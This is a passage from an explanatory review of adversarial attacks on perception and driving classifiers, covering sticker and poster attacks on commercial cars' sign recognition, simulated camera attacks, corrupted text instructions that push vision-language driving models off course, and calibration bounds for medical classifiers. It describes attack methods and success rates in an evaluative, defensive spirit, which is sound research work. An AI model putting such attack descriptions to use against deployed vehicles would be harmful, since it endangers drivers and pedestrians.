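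Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. Their test does have an advantage over any test of a network alone, because it includes everything between the sign and the dashboard. The 28 failures are evidence about the cars and stickers tested, and guarantee nothing about untried attacks.

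### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Part of the gap may come from how cars store detected signs. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

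To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of m independent moments, the chances are

hiding: pᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten moments has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of hiding it at all ten. An attack with only a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of doing so at least once. The second attack is nearly twice as likely to affect what the car displays, even though it is far weaker at each moment.

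Treating the results at different moments as independent is unrealistic, because the stickers, the light and the network stay the same from one moment to the next. If the first result determined all the others, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and appearing 10%. Real cases probably lie between full independence and full dependence, with hiding succeeding 35% to 90% of the time and appearing 10% to 65%. In the drives, each of the 30 combinations gave the same result three times in a row, which suggests strong dependence.

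Speed also affects how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a sign is visible from 30 metres and the car needs a second to register it. At 5 miles per hour, the car has about 13 chances to register the sign. If an attack has a 90% chance of working each time, independently, it would work every time on about 25% of drives. At 30 miles per hour, the car has only about two chances, and the attack would work both times on 81% of drives. The slow drives on the roof may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

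Success also varies with distance. In a test on the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in almost every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but when Wang and colleagues put the rates for each distance into a version of the hiding formula, they got 6.6%. The same calculation lowered SIB's hiding rate from 87.1% to 45.1%, while the rate for SIB's attack that makes false signs appear rose from roughly 30% to 87.6%.

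This calculation counts a detection as a failed attack even if it comes too late to be useful. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour normally needs more than 10 metres to stop. RP2 hides the sign best at the distances where braking would have to begin, so 6.6% understates the danger it poses to a car that brakes by itself.

Memory also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. Car 1 did not keep stop signs in memory, so hiding one from it should have been easier, yet all six attempts failed. Car 2 did keep them in memory, and it was the only car on which any attack succeeded. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore matter a great deal, and nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect them.

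### Making a sign appear

A later attack, DiffSign, fits the prediction that producing false signs is easier than hiding real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it adjusts an image generator until YOLO v5 detects a chosen sign in a picture of something else, such as a panda. The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two commercial cars past them ten times for each arrangement, moving the car away from the site after each drive to clear its memory. A 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of drives.

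Memory can't explain all of the large difference from Wang and colleagues' 6.67%. DiffSign is a newer method, and the researchers tested it on different signs and possibly different cars. It also transferred unusually well between public detectors. In a digital test on eight of them, it produced a false stop sign in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB.

The DiffSign posters were less effective on people than on the cars. Of 121 participants, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. By majority vote the true class is "no sign", so the cars misclassified the posters.

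Both studies measured what the car displayed, but not whether a commercial car braked or how its driver reacted to a 5 km/h limit on a fast road.

### From wrong labels to crashes

Researchers usually study crashes in simulators. In a closed-loop test, the driving system's decisions move the simulated car, which changes what its cameras record next. The car may recover from a brief mistake or end up in a position from which it cannot recover. The systems in these tests plan a path or control the car directly instead of choosing from a list of classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

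In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two driving systems, TransFuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in the simulator CARLA. They attacked only the cameras. One attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another imitated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, and a third made small digital changes that cause a detector to report objects that are not there.

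The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Frames blurred | TransFuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
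| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

The simulator produced 20 frames a second, and blurring about two of them each second was enough to lower TransFuser's score to 36. Scores fell as blur affected more frames, but the other attacks showed no such pattern. With strong electromagnetic interference in every frame, Interfuser scored 60. With interference in every fourth frame it scored 12.6, and in every eleventh frame it scored 100, which was higher than its score with no attack.

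Chance probably explains much of this. Each score appears to come from a single drive, because most are exact products of the penalties and an average over several drives seldom would be. A single extra collision lowers a score from 60 to 36. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller differences mean little without repeated drives on other routes.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares the views of three cameras at two successive moments. It correctly identified all 4,450 test cases, which came from a different route. But the attacks in these cases were of the same kinds as those used to set up the detector, and none was designed to evade it. The tests of DEM, the screening method for aircraft, had the same limitations.

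### A car that stops and a car that leaves the road

A single measure of driving can be misleading. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of SimLingo, a driving system built on a vision-language model, on ten simulated routes. The attacks, including the paper's own, AFM, altered one camera frame in ten. The table gives averages over the routes.

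| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.33% | 14.97% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23.12% | 16.26% | 2.4 | 70% |
| NCF (recolours the picture) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| AFM | 17.29% | 40.06% | 1.5 | 60% |

The NCF attack reduced route completion the most but caused no collisions, because the car never started moving. FGSM let the car travel furthest and caused the most collisions. A stationary car may be safe in a side street but dangerous on a motorway, so a safety case needs to include the kinds of failure as well as the distance covered.

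The AFM attack takes about 6.7 seconds to alter one picture. That is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second, so the attack can keep up only in a simulator, which can be paused while each frame is altered. The paper suggests altering only a few critical frames or printing the pattern in advance, but the closed-loop experiments did not test either idea.

The attack was also much less effective on a system it was not designed for. In tests on single pictures, it succeeded on SimLingo about 87% of the time by day. Pictures altered to fool SimLingo succeeded on TransFuser 12.8% of the time, and those altered to fool TransFuser succeeded on SimLingo 46.7% of the time. Memory for signs played no part in either of these last two results, which supports the view that memory is only part of the reason the sticker attacks failed on commercial cars.

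### Misspelt instructions

Some newer driving systems also take instructions in words, an additional input that can be reworded or misspelled without changing its meaning. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a short explanation of the situation and plan a path. The researchers scrambled words, changed capital letters and introduced typing errors in the instructions, but did not alter the camera images.

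In 50 closed-loop simulations, each model received a newly corrupted text, chosen at random, at every step. The attack succeeded in 72% of simulations with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. It counted as successful if the car's extra deviation from the recorded route exceeded a threshold over any sufficiently long stretch. Simulated drives vary somewhat even without an attack, so chance may account for some of these successes.

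In a separate test on recorded scenes, the attacker could try many corruptions and keep one that worked. When the corruption worsened Alpamayo 1's planned path, the predicted collision rate in the affected scenes rose from about 9.8% to 15.6%. When it changed the model's explanation instead, the predicted collision rate fell slightly. Often only one of them changed, the explanation or the path, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the car will drive sensibly.

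A simple defence, which corrects spelling against a short list of expected words and removes odd characters, cut the success rate of attacks on the explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop an attacker who adapts to it.

### Recorded drives and a real Audi

Recorded traffic is more realistic than a simulator in some respects, but it can't show how the consequences of a mistake unfold. *Off the Rails* (2026) used such recordings to test the effect of printed patches on driving planners. On one recording, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. All of these rates are multiples of one-twelfth, so the recording may have supplied as few as twelve cases. Better evidence comes from the average over a larger set of recordings, where the share of cases in which a planner called DiffusionDrive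 came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three prediction models on a real Audi Q8 as it drove through junctions in Ingolstadt. The models predicted the car's path but never steered the car. Without an attack, all three were very accurate. Under a PGD attack, the predicted end point was up to about 8 metres off.

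The attack changed the 97 numbers that describe the scene to the model, such as the car's speed, the curve of the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. Each number could change by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. That is negligible for a speed in metres per second, but for lane curvature in inverse metres it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. An attacker would also need access to the car's software to change the numbers directly. For both reasons the attack was unrealistic, even though using a real car made the inputs realistic.

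### How far to trust a diagnosis

In medicine, a classifier's confidence can matter as much as its decision. A doctor may accept a diagnosis given with 95% confidence but order another test at 60%. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. None of the robustness tests described so far would detect an attack that raises the confidence from 60% to 95% without changing the diagnosis.

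Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit this damage. Their method sorts a classifier's decisions into groups by confidence. In each group, the calibration error is the difference between the average confidence and the share of decisions that are correct. For changes up to an L2 size of R, they bound this error by

error on unaltered images + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + L · R.

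The middle term allows for the limited number of images, m, with α set to 0.05. L estimates how fast the confidence can change with the image. For a group of 100 images with an average confidence of 85%, an accuracy of 80%, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.05, or about 0.24. The classifier could therefore be right between about 61% and 100% of the time, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 images.

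The method was tested on eleven tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images including blood cells, skin lesions and retinas. The tests included attacks with FGSM, PGD and two related methods, as well as random noise. On the eight tasks where the training and test images were similar, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the groups. Two simpler methods succeeded in less than half of the groups.

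The bound failed in one group in ten under the attacks that the researchers tried, so a certificate with 90% coverage is not a proof. These failures may occur because L is only an estimate, taken from the gradient at the original image, and because the middle term measures only chance variation in the sample. If the confidence is below one half, an attack may change the diagnosis without moving it out of its group, and the formula does not limit the resulting loss of accuracy. The bound is also loose. For the two smaller of three vision transformers, it typically differed from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

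In the other three tasks, which involve images of organs, the training and test images differed, and the bound held in only 23% to 57% of the groups with a ResNet-18. These are benchmark images, not hospital records, but hospitals should expect the same difficulty. The calculation assumes that new patients' images resemble those used to set the bound, and a new scanner can break that assumption even without an attack.

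Calibration can also fail when the images look the same but the proportion of patients with the disease changes. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of tumours and wrongly reports a tumour in 5% of healthy patients. At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have a tumour, 64% of its positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have one, only 14% of its positive results are correct. Every decision may still be stable, but a confidence that was right in the clinic is far too high for screening. A hospital therefore has to check a classifier on its own patients, even if the classifier has a robustness certificate.

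### Which failures reach the record

Manipulation is harder to recognise after an accident than fog, glare or a new scanner, so accident reports may not show how often each causes deployed classifiers to fail. Weather stations record fog, and a hospital knows when it replaced a scanner. But Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like ordinary graffiti, and an attacker may remove such stickers before anyone investigates. An altered image file may leave no visible trace.

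If investigators recognised 80% of failures caused by fog but only 10% of those caused by stickers, and both kinds were equally common, the record would contain eight fog cases for every sticker case. A record made up mostly of ordinary failures is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

Research and press reports have a different bias, toward attacks that work on real cars, because these make better stories than failures. Wang and colleagues note that the early sign attacks received wide public attention. Their own 28 failures are valuable partly because researchers seldom report so many. Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers about their results but did not publish which car had missed the stop sign, and the DiffSign researchers hid the brands of the cars they fooled. Withholding these names protects drivers while the manufacturers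 work on a repair, but it also prevents the public from matching a known weakness to later accidents.

A better record would include the classifier's input image, output and confidence, and the number of decisions it made without an accident. Investigators could then run the same image through the classifier again and look for signs of tampering. They would need the number of accident-free decisions to calculate a failure rate, even if they had a complete list of accidents.
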